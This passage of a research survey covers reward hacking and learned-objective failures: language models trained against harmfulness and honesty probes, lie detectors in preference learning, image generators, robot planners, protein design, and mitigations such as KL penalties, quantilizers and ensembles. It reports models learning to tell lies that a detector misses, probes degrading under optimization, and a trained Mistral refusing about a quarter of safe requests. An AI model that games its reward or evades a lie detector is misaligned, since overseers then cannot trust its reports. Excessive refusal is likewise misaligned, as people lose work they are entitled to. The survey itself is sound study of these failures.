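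Finally, the concept can persist in a nonlinear form. Suppose u is 1 for a water background and −1 for land, c is 1 or −1 for some independent feature of the bird, and a layer stores c and the product c·u. Neither number alone reveals the background, and no weighted sum of the two does so reliably. But multiplying them gives c · c · u = u, so a nonlinear probe or a later layer can recover u exactly.

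Erasing linear information about the background from a middle layer had a similar effect. A new linear probe on that layer had an AUROC of 0.59, close to chance, while a nonlinear probe scored above 0.98. Two layers later, linear probes worked again. In a small artificial network, a nonlinear encoding took over when the researchers repeated a linear erasure at least every 10 steps. With 20 or more steps between erasures, the network had time to rebuild a linear encoding instead.

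Fel and colleagues found little sign of nonlinear encoding when they trained language models to be harmless. Nonlinear probes scored only 0.02 to 0.04 higher in AUROC than new linear probes, and the gap was similar without any penalty for harm. They also note that the three possibilities may not be the only ones, especially in larger models.

### Fixed probes and frozen models

Two groups appear to disagree about whether developers should update a probe during training. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, Libon, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) trained two language models that readily answered harmful requests. They passed gradients through a harmfulness probe into the models' activations. With a fixed probe, the measured violation fell to zero, but the answers remained quite harmful, scoring above 0.40 on a 0-to-1 scale. Updating the probe after each step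 made the answers much less harmful.

The fixed probe failed because the model it read kept changing. Fel and colleagues instead froze the model that supplied the activations and used the probe's reading only as a reward. For comparison, they ran Libon and colleagues' updated-probe method. The table gives results on prompts that were not used to choose which version of each model to report.

| Model and training | Harmfulness | Safe requests answered | Original probe's AUROC |
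|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, before training | 0.73 | 91% | 0.87 |
| Mistral 7B, updated probe | 0.21 | 91% | 0.64 |
| Mistral 7B, frozen model | 0.01 | 67% | 0.84 |
| Llama 3 8B, before training | 0.72 | 89% | 0.87 |
| Llama 3 8B, updated probe | 0.30 | 86% | 0.52 |
| Llama 3 8B, frozen model | 0.03 | 81% | 0.85 |

The frozen model gave less harmful answers, and the original probe remained useful. Fel and colleagues describe the downside as "a few more refusals", but this understates it for Mistral, which stopped answering about a quarter of the safe requests it used to answer. Each setting had only one run.

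The updated probes had their own side effects. Training against a harmfulness probe teaches a model to avoid harmful responses without specifying what it should write instead. In one example from Libon and colleagues, their trained Llama answered a request for a bomb-making tutorial with a recipe for chicken fajitas as a "bomb dish". Explicit refusals made up at most 1% of responses in the versions they selected, while broken text was common, particularly from Mistral.

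Their honesty training had fewer such problems. Qwen3-14B's honesty under pressure rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe, and its answers stayed coherent.

Short runs may make all of these methods look safer than they are. After 400 updates with gradients passing through the probe, the original probe's AUROC on Mistral was 0.30, so it tended to rank harmful answers below safe ones. Longer training against the frozen model damaged the probe less, but the answers became useless, turning into long moralizing passages or repeated refusals. The proxy stayed high because these answers received low harmfulness scores. Fel and colleagues leave open whether their largely favorable monitoring results will hold for the largest models and training runs.

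### Lie detectors in the labeling process

A probe can also influence training without scoring the model's answers directly. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) used a probe to decide which answers needed careful checking. Their dataset has about 65,000 prompts, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer. They trained a lie detector on 5% of it and simulated two kinds of labeler for the rest. A cheap labeler preferred the lies the detector missed, and an expensive one recognized the lies the detector flagged. In effect, an undetected lie earned 2 points, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1. They trained a reward model on the resulting comparisons, then used its scores to train a language model.

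An undetected lie earns 2 points, a detected lie loses 1, and the truth earns 1. If the detector catches a share p of lies, a random lie earns 2(1 − p) − p = 2 − 3p points on average, which is more than the truth earns only if p is below one third. A model that couldn't tell which lies would escape detection should therefore be honest when the detector catches 70% of them. Yet with detectors that caught about 70% of lies or fewer, reinforcement learning produced models that lied in more than 85% of their answers. They had learned to tell the kinds of lies that the detector missed. With a detector that caught 95% of lies, only 8% of answers were deceptive.

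A strong KL penalty also prevented lying, even with a detector that caught only about 70% of lies. With a weak penalty, about 90% of answers were undetected lies, and at the weakest setting they all followed one template. Training directly on the comparisons, without a reward model, kept deception below 25% with realistic detectors. Cundy and Gleave suggest this gives the model less opportunity to discover what fools the detector, because the model never tries out its own answers during training.

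Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, including Cundy and Gleave, repeated the experiment on larger models in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026). When the detector caught 99% of the lies in the dataset, undetected lies fell from 34% of answers for a model with 1 billion weights to 14% for one with 405 billion. The evaluation counted a lie as detected only if its detector score was very high, so the detector settings used in training might have caught some of the lies counted as undetected.

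Detectors trained on other data kept undetected lies nearly as rare, but they raised many more false alarms. For Qwen models, a detector trained on another dataset and set to catch 90% of lies also flagged more than 30% of truthful answers. The expensive labelers would have to check all of these, which defeats much of the purpose of having a detector.

### Goodfire's stake and the held-out test

Goodfire has said its long-term aim is to use interpretability to guide training, and Prasad and colleagues presented their work as the first concrete demonstration. The company therefore has an interest in favorable results. Libon and colleagues, from research institutes in Zurich and Tübingen, provide some independent support. They also found that training against probes can change behavior and that new linear probes still detect harmfulness and dishonesty afterward. But they did not test rewards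 from a frozen model, the version best supported by Goodfire's results.

Critics often call training on interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique", after a 2025 essay by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz. *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* gives the basic objection, that optimizing against such a tool eventually degrades it, but leaves open whether Goodfire's approach differs enough to avoid this. A reply to the post argues that some ways of connecting interpretability to rewards are harmful and others may be good, and that the field needs a theory to tell them apart.

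Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, defends studying the technique in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026). He doesn't know whether using it on the most advanced models would do more good than harm, but thinks it's a mistake not to find out. One reply objects less to the research than to the possibility that Goodfire might sell the technique to leading AI companies. It argues that interpretability tools should serve as a held-out test of whether a model is aligned, and that a test loses its value if developers train on it.

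Training a new probe afterward only partly answers this objection. Fel and colleagues tested their harmfulness probes on existing answers from a public dataset, and their Countdown probes on attempts by the original model. Good results on this data show that probes can still detect familiar kinds of misbehavior in the trained model's representations. To check whether training has produced a new kind, a developer needs labeled examples of it, which are hardest to collect when the misbehavior is designed to look acceptable.

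## Learned objectives in image generation, robot planning and protein design

Misbehavior that looks acceptable is hard to label, but many results in image generation, robot planning and protein design are easy to check. Anyone can see whether a portrait shows sunglasses, a simulator records whether a robot arm reached its target, and a laboratory can measure how much of a protein dissolves. Researchers can therefore check whether a high score on a learned objective corresponds to the intended result.

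### Tuning an image generator to a score

Developers improve a text-to-image generator by using a network that scores its pictures. The simplest score, often called CLIPScore, is the similarity CLIP computes between the picture and the prompt. Aesthetic Score comes from a small network that predicts a picture's appeal from its CLIP embedding, and HPS (Human Preference Score) comes from a version of CLIP fine-tuned on people's preferences. Other rewards come from object detectors, which detect the things the prompt mentions, and from language models that take images as input.

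Developers can use the score to train the generator, either by reinforcement learning or by passing the score's gradient directly into the generator's weights. They can also leave the generator unchanged and adjust a single picture, or the random noise the generator turns into a picture.

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained the image generator Janus-Pro with four rewards: HPS, an object detector, a language model that judges whether the picture matches the prompt, and HPS combined with the detector. Training on any one of the first three mainly raised that reward's own score and closely related ones. Training on HPS raised the pictures' aesthetic scores but lowered their scores for showing the right objects, and the scores began to collapse after about 1,200 steps. Training on the detector or the language model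 raised the object scores but lowered the aesthetic ones.

The generator produced vivid, oversaturated colors when rewarded by HPS, and plain scenes built around the requested objects when rewarded by the detector or the language model. It also made structural errors under all four rewards, such as distorted tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

To see whether the rewards penalize such errors, the researchers collected 202 pairs of pictures in which people had judged one picture sound and the other flawed. They also tested their own reward, ArtifactReward, which is the probability that a language model answers "no" when asked whether a picture contains unrealistic flaws. An automatic procedure had refined the wording of this question using about 200 labeled pictures.

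| Reward | Sound picture scored higher | Tie | Flawed picture scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 |
| Object detector | 46 | 143 | 13 |
| Prompt-matching language model | 39 | 149 | 14 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 |

HPS did little better than chance, and Aesthetic Score did worse. The detector usually gave both pictures the same score, presumably because both contained the requested objects. Adding the detector to HPS could therefore do little about structural errors.

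These figures explain why training didn't remove the errors, but they don't show that training caused them. The results on the WISE benchmark are better evidence of harm. In WISE, GPT-4o rates pictures for realism, appeal and consistency with the prompt. The table gives results for the versions of Janus-Pro with 1 billion and 7 billion weights.

| Training reward | Realism, 1B | Overall, 1B | Realism, 7B | Overall, 7B |
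|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| HPS | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| HPS and detector | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.49 |

Training with HPS improved the small generator on every measure, but it made the large one less realistic and slightly worse overall. This is probably because the small generator had many faults that HPS penalizes, while the large one had fewer. GPT-4o is also a learned judge, but it was not used in training.

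### A higher score without the sunglasses

Zhou, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *FASTER*, describe a method for editing one picture at a time. For a source picture s, it aims to produce an edited picture y with a probability proportional to

p(y)^γ · exp(β · r(y) − α · D(s, y)),

where p(y) is the picture's probability under a pretrained image generator, r(y) is the reward and D(s, y) measures how much the picture has changed. The weights γ, β and α set the importance of each part. If γ is 1 and β is 10, a picture with 0.5 more reward can be 148 times less plausible (e⁵) and still be an equally likely result.

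In one example, optimizing CLIPScore to add sunglasses to a face raised the score from 0.223 to 0.356, but no sunglasses appeared. A different edit did add them, but scored only 0.271. The failure isn't surprising, since CLIP also gives very high scores to images that look like noise. However, this is a single example, which Zhou and colleagues chose to show the need for another source of guidance.

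That guidance came from the pretrained generator. The method adds heavy noise to the edited picture and compares the generator's predictions for two descriptions, one of the original picture and one of the desired result. The difference between the predictions shows how to change the picture so that the second description fits better. Heavy noise hides fine detail, which probably makes it harder to satisfy this objective with faint patterns.

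The method averaged a CLIPScore of 0.354 across 300 facial edits, compared with 0.265 for the best of six other methods. It also had the best average on ImageReward, a preference score it hadn't optimized, but its HPS was the second lowest of the seven. In a style-transfer task, it ranked first on the measure it optimized and second to last on a separate measure of similarity to the reference picture.

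The two kinds of score agreed better when the task was to turn one type of object or animal into another, with the score of an adversarially trained classifier as the reward. The method raised this score to 29.9, compared with 21.6 for the next best method, and also had the highest CLIPScore, which it hadn't optimized. This fits the earlier evidence that robust classifiers' scores stay more meaningful when optimized, though the tasks differ in too many ways for a direct comparison.

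The weight on the reward also matters. With ImageReward as the target, the largest weight raised the score little more than moderate weights did, while HPS, CLIPScore and Aesthetic Score all got worse as the search continued. Zhou and colleagues set γ to zero in these runs, so only the penalty for changing the source picture limited the search. The test used only three pictures, with one run for each setting.

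Hwang, Kim and Sung (2025), in *Moment- and Power-Spectrum-Based Gaussianity Regularization for Text-to-Image Models*, limit the search earlier, at the generator's input noise. Their generator turns 65,536 random numbers into a picture, and the optimizer adjusts those numbers. The generator expects independent draws from a normal distribution, so they penalize noise that doesn't look like such draws. They check both the values and the noise's frequency spectrum, because noise with the right values in a regular pattern still produces degraded pictures. They report higher rewards than with earlier penalties, without the loss of realism that reward hacking usually brings.

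### Planning toward a goal in a learned space

Robot planners such as V-JEPA 2's also optimize a learned score, the distance to a goal's embedding. Parthasarathy, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, study planners of this kind. The encoder is frozen, and the predictor, or world model, f computes the next embedding from the current one and an action:

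ẑₜ₊₁ = f(ẑₜ, aₜ).

The planner applies f repeatedly and looks for the sequence of H actions that minimizes

‖ẑ_{H+1} − z_goal‖²,

where z_goal is the embedding of an image of the goal. This objective is less open-ended than a cat score, because its best possible value is zero and the true goal state achieves it. But a wrong prediction can also bring the distance close to zero.

The world model learns only to predict one step ahead in recorded trajectories, but the planner can try any actions, including ones not in the recordings. In one task, an agent has to pass through a door into another room. If the world model wrongly predicts that an unusual movement leads through the wall, that movement may look like the shortest route.

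Errors also build up along a plan. Suppose each prediction increases the existing error by 50% and adds a new error of 0.01. After five steps, the error is 0.01 × (1 + 1.5 + 2.25 + 3.375 + 5.0625), or about 0.13, which is 13 times the error of a single step.

Many planners search by repeatedly sampling actions. Gradient-based planning instead adjusts the actions in the direction that most reduces the predicted distance, which is much faster. It had usually given worse results, and Parthasarathy and colleagues suggest that this may be because the search enters regions where the world model is wrong, or because it gets stuck when the predicted distance changes unevenly as the actions change.

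Researchers tried two remedies, online training and adversarial training. Online training runs the planner, carries out its actions in a simulator, and trains the world model on what actually happened. Adversarial training alters the recorded embeddings and actions, using the min-max method developed for image classifiers, and trains the model to predict the recorded outcome despite the changes. Adversarial training needs no simulator, but it assumes that a slightly different action leads to the same result, so the changes have to stay small. Large changes to the embeddings made planning worse.

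The table compares the results on six simulated tasks, with 50 attempts per task and method. The planner chose new actions after each observation.

| Task | Original model, gradients | Online training, gradients | Adversarial training, gradients | Original model, sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 76% | 76% | 92% | 92% |
| Moving a ball through a maze | 68% | 88% | 98% | 92% |
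| Passing through a door | 80% | 80% | 96% | 82% |
| Reaching with a two-joint arm | 42% | not tested | 76% | 66% |
| Arranging small particles (0–100) | 74 | not tested | 79 | 80 |
| Arranging a rope (0–100) | 18 | not tested | 39 | 39 |

With adversarial training, gradient-based planning matched or beat sampling on most tasks in about a tenth of the time. Adversarial training also raised a different world model's success rate from 72% to 82% at pushing the block and from 74% to 80% at passing through the door.

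Online training helped in only one of three tasks, although it addresses the exploitation problem most directly. In the block task, the original model made larger errors on the planner's action sequences than on recorded ones. Online training removed this gap, but the success rate stayed at 76%, so wrong predictions can be only part of the problem. Adversarial training also made the predicted distance change more smoothly with the actions, which may be why it worked better.

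Replanning after each new observation also made a large difference. When the planner chose all its actions at the start, the original model succeeded 54% of the time at pushing the block, 24% in the maze and 10% at the door. Replanning raised these rates to 76%, 68% and 80%, though some of this gain may come from having more chances to reach the goal. At the door, adversarial training without replanning raised success only from 10% to 34%. Parthasarathy and colleagues haven't tested the method on a real robot.

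### Confident predictions for proteins that don't dissolve

Protein design provides the clearest case of a learned objective failing outside the computer. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 common kinds, and the chain usually folds into a particular shape. AlphaFold2 is a network that predicts the shape from the sequence and gives a confidence score, which estimates how accurate the prediction is. Designers can also search for a sequence whose predicted shape has a high confidence score, a method they call hallucination. A chain of 100 amino acids has about 10¹³⁰ possible sequences, and evolution has produced only a tiny fraction of them.

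*Hallucinating symmetric protein assemblies* (Wicky, Milles and colleagues, 2022) used this method to design symmetric groups of identical protein chains. The search started from a random sequence and made random changes, favoring those that raised AlphaFold2's confidence and the symmetry of the predicted group. It typically settled on a structure within a few hundred steps. Many of the predicted shapes were unlike any known protein.

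Wicky and colleagues chose 150 designs with confidence scores above 0.7 and produced them in *E. coli*. Almost none of the proteins dissolved in significant amounts, and the median yield was 9 milligrams per liter of culture. A few dissolved slightly, but none of these had both the right number of chains and the expected kind of structure. The researchers suspected that the search had found adversarial sequences, and compared them to the unrealistic pictures produced by maximizing an image classifier's output.

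They then kept the shapes but replaced the sequences using ProteinMPNN, a network described in *Robust deep learning based protein sequence design using ProteinMPNN* (Dauparas, Anishchenko and colleagues, 2022). The network takes a backbone, the path of the chain in space without the side groups that distinguish one amino acid from another, and predicts the amino acids one at a time. It learned to do this from measured structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. For natural backbones, it picks the natural amino acid at 52.4% of positions, compared with 32.9% for Rosetta, an older program based on physics.

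Of 96 designs with new sequences, 71 produced large amounts of soluble protein (Dauparas and colleagues count 73). The median yield was 247 milligrams per liter, 27 times the earlier figure. Fifty designs had the expected size, and further measurements confirmed the right number of chains for at least 21. The researchers tried to crystallize 19 designs and obtained structures for seven, which differed from the designs by a median of 0.6 ångströms, less than half the length of a typical bond between carbon atoms.

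AlphaFold2's confidence was therefore a useful guide to the shape but a poor guide to the sequence. The second batch used only some of the original backbones and had to pass a stricter computer check, but these differences can hardly explain such a large gap.

The second batch also involved much less optimization against AlphaFold2. For each backbone, Wicky and colleagues drew 24 to 48 sequences from ProteinMPNN and used AlphaFold2 only to check them. Keeping the best of 48 samples shifts the distribution of sequences away from ProteinMPNN's by a KL divergence of at most 2.9 nats, whereas the original search ran AlphaFold2 hundreds of times for each design.

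The designers could have used a different structure predictor, an updated version of RoseTTAFold, to detect the problem. It gave confident predictions for almost all the ProteinMPNN sequences but not for most of the original ones. The original design process had thus exploited errors largely specific to AlphaFold2.

Some of ProteinMPNN's improvement in the AlphaFold2 case probably came from better sequence design in general, rather than from undoing this exploitation. ProteinMPNN also rescued designs whose sequences came from Rosetta, which optimizes a physical energy formula. In one set of ring-shaped designs, 40% of the Rosetta proteins dissolved and none were confirmed to have the correct number of chains. With ProteinMPNN, 88% dissolved and 27.7% were confirmed to have the correct number.

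### When natural sequences are the wrong model

In *Computational design of soluble and functional membrane protein analogues*, Goverde, Pacesa and colleagues (2024) found that the standard ProteinMPNN didn't help them design soluble versions of proteins that normally sit in a cell's membrane. These membrane proteins have oily surfaces that suit the membrane but make them clump together in water.

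Sequences designed with AlphaFold2 alone had few oily amino acids on the surface, but none of the proteins dissolved. Replacing the sequences with ones from ProteinMPNN brought the oily surfaces back, probably because its training data included membrane proteins with similar shapes. Steering ProteinMPNN toward water-loving amino acids helped only slightly.

The designers then retrained ProteinMPNN on soluble proteins only. With this version, 10 of 13 designs for one type of membrane protein dissolved, as did 13 of 15 for another. The standard version had produced sequences typical of natural proteins with those shapes, as intended, but the designers wanted soluble versions, which don't occur in nature.

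### Testing designs by folding them again

Protein designers now routinely redesign the sequences their searches produce. *AlphaDesign* (Jendrusch, Yang and colleagues, 2025) searches for sequences with high AlphaFold2 confidence, then replaces them with sequences generated by a network trained on the Protein Data Bank. It checks the results with AlphaFold2 and a second predictor, ESMFold. Replacing the sequences improved the predicted solubility of 98.6% of the single-chain designs.

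For a test in living cells, the researchers designed proteins to block a bacterial toxin. Of 88 designs, 17 significantly restored the growth of bacteria that were producing the toxin. They then tried to produce the 11 most active designs and purified seven. One of these was probably unfolded in isolation, and the other six had about the expected mix of structural elements.

BindCraft, a program by Pacesa and colleagues, also uses AlphaFold2 to design binders, proteins that attach to a chosen target. Jendrusch and colleagues describe it as the only other work of this kind to go beyond short chains. In *Limitations of the refolding pipeline for de novo protein design*, Korbeld, Viliuga and Fürst (2026) count BindCraft's tight binders for medically relevant targets among the field's notable achievements.

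Korbeld and colleagues question how designers choose which proteins to make. In the usual test, called refolding, a model predicts a structure from the designed sequence, and designers compare it with the intended structure. A design typically passes if the model's confidence in its prediction is at least 70 out of 100 and the two structures differ by no more than 2 ångströms, although the thresholds vary between studies.

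To see whether this test rejects bad sequences, Korbeld and colleagues took 50 natural proteins and replaced some of the amino acids at random. AlphaFold2 often receives a set of related natural sequences along with the target sequence. With this help, over 60% of sequences still passed after 30% of their amino acids had changed. Even with a confidence threshold of 85, about 30% passed. The related sequences seem to let AlphaFold2 infer the natural shape, even if the altered protein could no longer fold into it. The team didn't produce the altered proteins. But Rosetta rated them as less stable and more likely to clump, and far fewer random changes usually stop a protein from folding.

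Without the related sequences, almost nothing passed once 20% of the amino acids had changed. Designers of entirely new proteins usually run the test without them, so the worst results don't apply to their work. But the test was also more lenient toward ProteinMPNN's sequences. Nearly 60% of them still passed after random changes to 10% of their amino acids, compared with about 10% of natural sequences. ESMFold's results were almost the same for both kinds of sequence.

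Refolding gives some information about how well a design works. Among the shorter AlphaDesign proteins, those whose predicted structure was within 1 ångström of the design blocked the toxin better on average, though only eight designs met this standard. But refolding with AlphaFold2 can't detect errors that a search against AlphaFold2 has exploited. All 150 of the original designs that Wicky and colleagues tested had high AlphaFold2 confidence.

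### What made the difference

A second model helped when it was sensitive to something the first one was not. RoseTTAFold assigned low confidence to most of the sequences that exploited AlphaFold2. But adding an object detector to HPS did not remove the duplicated limbs, because neither score reliably penalized them. The choice of second model therefore matters more than the number of models. The second model's score is also most reliable as a check if the search hasn't used it.

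A prior over natural inputs, meaning a model of which inputs are typical, made the largest measured difference in protein design. ProteinMPNN worked partly because designers sampled from it instead of searching for whatever scored highest. They could also replace the sequence while keeping the shape, which AlphaFold2 had scored accurately. In an image or an essay, it is harder to separate what the score measures well from what it measures badly. Image generators start with their own prior, but reinforcement learning changes it, and training with HPS made the larger Janus-Pro's images less realistic than before.

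Each field used real measurements differently. The robot planner received a new observation after every action, so it could correct a bad prediction before acting again. In image generation, about 200 labeled pictures were enough to build a reward that recognized structural errors. In protein design, only laboratory tests could show that the first 150 sequences had failed, and designers still use such tests to choose which designs to keep. If each AlphaDesign protein has a 19% chance of working, independently of the others, ten designs have an 88% chance of including at least one that works. A score that is wrong four times out of five can therefore still be useful, as long as testing is affordable and failures do little damage. About a third of the 88 proteins showed signs of being toxic to the bacteria that made them, which mattered little on a laboratory plate.

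## Ways to limit the damage from a flawed objective

A laboratory can make ten protein designs and throw away the failures. Someone who trains a language model on a reward model's score usually can't check the results as easily, and may notice a failure only after training. Developers therefore try to reduce the damage in advance. They can limit the search, lower the scores that seem least reliable, plan for the worst reward function that fits the data, or repair the scorer.

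### KL penalties and early stopping

The most common way to limit the search is a KL penalty, whose weight is usually written β. The policy that best balances the score against the penalty gives each answer y a probability proportional to

π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β),

where π₀(y) is the answer's probability under the original model and r(y) is its score. If β is 1, a one-point lead over another answer multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by 2.7. In practice β can be much smaller. Tamber and colleagues scaled their rewards to a standard deviation of about 1 and set β to 0.01 or 0.02. At 0.01, the formula would multiply the ratio by e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³, for the same one-point lead. Training stops long before the policy gets there, so the number of steps probably limits the search as much as the penalty does.

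A stronger penalty can reduce performance. Tamber and colleagues trained a Llama model on an ordinary reward model and compared it directly with its untrained version. The trained model led by 16 percentage points with β at 0.01, but by only 12 with β at 0.02. These runs had apparently not reached overoptimization, where a stronger penalty would have helped. Gao and colleagues also varied the penalty and found that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved. The penalty made the policy stop moving sooner, much as early stopping would.

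Early stopping means ending training when the outputs are at their best, which works only if someone can recognize that moment. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) found that policies trained on ordinary reward models did best after about 50 steps in one setup and 80 in another. They could locate these peaks because they had other, more trusted judges. In *Offline Model-Based Optimization*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) review a harder case, in which designers have a fixed set of measurements and can't test new candidates. One well-known method stops after 50 steps of gradient ascent.

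Both limits also assume that outputs close to the original model's are safe to reward. Kwa and colleagues' theorem on heavy tails shows that this assumption can fail, because a policy can exploit a rare, enormous error while its KL divergence from the original model stays near zero.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, proposed a limit with a simple guarantee. *New paper* (2015), MIRI's announcement of the work, gives the example of a program designed to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash. A maximizer would pick the plan with the highest expected profit. Taylor's quantilizer starts from a base distribution of plans, such as those a human trader might choose, ranks them by expected profit, and picks one at random from the top fraction q.

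If q is 0.01, the quantilizer discards 99% of the base distribution and makes each remaining plan 100 times as likely. No plan's probability can therefore grow by a factor of more than 1/q. Let Q be the base distribution, P the quantilizer's distribution, and c(x) the harm that plan x does and that the score leaves out. As long as c(x) is never negative,

E_P[c] = Σ P(x) · c(x) ≤ (1/q) · Σ Q(x) · c(x) = (1/q) · E_Q[c].

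If human traders' plans cause a crash one time in a million, the quantilizer's plans cause one at most one time in 10,000. The rate reaches this limit only if every plan that causes a crash is among the most profitable 1%. If crashes have nothing to do with profit, the rate stays at one in a million. The limit holds even if nobody knows what the harm is or why the score misses it.

The quantilizer still raises scores considerably. If the scores are normally distributed, the top 1% average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean. Best-of-n sampling with an n of 100 averages 2.51. It also makes no output more than 100 times as likely, so developers who use it already have the same guarantee, with n in place of 1/q.

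The quantilizer's guarantee depends on how often plans in the base distribution cause harm. If the traders' plans cause a crash once in 1,000 times and q is 1%, the quantilizer's chance of causing a crash is at most 10%. The base distribution must also contain good plans often enough. If only one plan in a billion would work, q has to be about one billionth, and the bound on harm rises to a billion times the base level.

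The condition that c is never negative matters too. Suppose half of the base plans do great harm and half do equally great good. Their average net harm is zero, but a quantilizer could pick only the harmful plans. Designers therefore have to count harms without subtracting benefits.

The bound also applies to only a single choice. An agent that quantilizes each of ten successive decisions can make a particular sequence up to 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, times as likely as under the base distribution. To keep the factor at 100, the agent has to quantilize once over whole plans, which requires a base distribution over such plans.

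### Lowering the score where models disagree

The next group of remedies changes the score rather than the search. Developers can optimize the average score from an ensemble, which is a set of reward models trained for the same task with different random seeds or data. Averaging reduces any error that occurs in only one of the models.

How much averaging several models helps depends on how similar their errors are. Suppose each model's error has a variance of 1 and any two models' errors have a correlation of 0.5. The average of five models then has an error variance of 0.5 + 0.5/5 = 0.6. With a thousand models it would still be about 0.5, because averaging can't reduce the error that the models share.

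A more cautious version of averaging, which Coste and colleagues studied in 2023, subtracts a penalty for disagreement among the models. If four models score an answer 0 and a fifth scores it 5, the average is 1 and the standard deviation is 2, so the average minus the standard deviation is −1. This works well when only one model overrates an answer. But if all five give a long, empty answer a 3 because they all overrate length, the penalty is zero and the answer keeps its 3.

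Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested ensembles of reward models in reinforcement learning and in choosing among finished answers. Ensembles did better than single reward models, and better still when their members came from separate pretraining runs rather than from one pretrained model fine-tuned several times. Even these ensembles failed to stop some kinds of reward hacking, because all the members made similar errors. This fits a proof in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) that, as an ensemble of unbiased reward models grows, the resulting policy approaches the one that the true reward would produce. If the members share a bias, the policy instead approaches the one that their biased average would produce.

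Disagreement between reward models is also a poor guide to the quality of ordinary answers. Bukharin and colleagues trained two reward models on the same gold-labeled comparisons with different seeds, then checked whether their disagreement predicted the gold score. The correlation was −0.05 on a language model's ordinary responses, so a penalty for disagreement would mostly add noise. It was −0.70 on responses found by searching for text that the first model scored high and the second scored very low, so the disagreement there largely reflects the second model's low scores.

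*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) reduces an action's reward more when an ensemble of networks disagrees more about the action's long-run value, or when annotators disagree more in rating it. Singha reports up to 93.6% fewer reward hacking incidents than with standard methods. The tests used small grid worlds, simulated robots and three simulated annotators. The method assumes that the average error in the reward is never larger than some increasing function of the disagreement. Reward models that share a preference for length or flattery violate this assumption, because they can be wrong without disagreeing.

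### Scorers that learn to be pessimistic

Training can also make a single scorer more conservative. *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2021) describes such a method for designing things like proteins or robots from a fixed set of measurements. While the scorer learns to predict the measurements, gradient ascent searches for new designs that it rates highly, and training lowers their scores. This is meant to keep the scorer from overestimating unfamiliar designs close to the data, so that the final search is less likely to select them.

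According to Kim and colleagues, the method uses 50 steps of gradient ascent both to find the overrated designs during training and to search for the final design. This match is important because 50 steps of twice the size can go up to twice as far and reach designs that training never corrected. Some later methods reportedly remain reliable in longer searches, but a designer can't confirm this for a new problem without new measurements.

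Pessimism also penalizes excellent designs along with bad ones, because training lowers the scores of new designs without measuring them. This is reasonable when a bad design is dangerous or expensive to make, but less so when failures are cheap, as in protein design.

### When the optimizer searches against the detector

A developer might train a detector to recognize unfamiliar inputs and subtract its reading from the reward, but the detector is also a learned score, and the optimizer will now search for inputs with a high reward and a low detector reading. If the detector catches 99.9% of nonsense strings, a search through a million of them will still include about 1,000 that it misses, and the optimizer will return the one with the highest reward.

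A KL penalty on a language model partly avoids this problem, because a computer can calculate the probability of any text under both the original model and the new one. For an agent that acts over many steps, the divergence has to cover the situations the agent reaches as well as its actions, and nobody can calculate this exactly in a complex environment. Laidlaw and colleagues' method therefore uses a discriminator, a network that learns to tell the new policy's behavior from the original's, to estimate how much more often the new policy does something.

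Liu and colleagues found that this estimate could lag behind the policy. The original implementation updated the discriminator only a few times after each policy change. The policies spent some time in situations that the reference policy never reached, although the penalty there should have been unlimited. Training the discriminator much more thoroughly greatly reduced that time. In simulations of a pandemic and of diabetes treatment, the discriminator detected no such situations for any policy, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it may have missed them.

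A search is less likely to find a detector's mistakes if the detector is used only to decide when to stop, because the search isn't optimized to lower the detector's score. Kim and colleagues describe a classifier that learns to distinguish the original designs from the optimized ones. The easier they are to tell apart, the further the search has moved from the originals, and the designer can stop it at a chosen limit.

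### Planning for the worst reward that fits the data

The max-min method of Liu and colleagues trains a policy against the worst-case true reward among those that have a given correlation r with the proxy under the reference policy. It updates this worst case as the policy changes, and it does not identify which scores are wrong.

The adversary's best choice has a simple form. It gives low rewards to whatever the policy does more often than the reference policy, as far as the correlation allows. Liu and colleagues solved for it exactly, which reduces the two-sided problem to maximizing

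r · G − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − G²),

where G is the policy's gain on the proxy in standard deviations and χ² is its chi-squared divergence from the reference policy. Suppose a policy has a G of 1 and a χ² of 2. If r is 0.8, the result is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, so the true reward must have improved. If r is 0.5, it is 0.5 − 0.87 = −0.37, and the true reward may have fallen.

The guarantee therefore depends on knowing the correlation r, and there is no established way to find it without the true reward. Liu and colleagues tried several values in each environment and kept the one whose policy had the best worst-case return. They chose 0.3 for a traffic simulation, 0.4 for a language model and 0.9 for diabetes treatment. Because they picked these values for performance and did not measure the real correlation, the true reward may lie outside the set of rewards that the policy was trained to handle.

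The max-min policies had higher worst-case returns than those from Laidlaw and colleagues' method and were competitive on the true reward. The higher worst-case returns are partly expected, because max-min training optimizes worst-case return. The evaluation also left out runs that reached situations unknown to the reference policy and reported separately how common such situations were. A broader test gives the method stronger support. Liu and colleagues drew 1,000 possible rewards at each of several correlations in the traffic and pandemic simulations, and the max-min policy had the highest average and the lowest variance over a wide range of those correlations.

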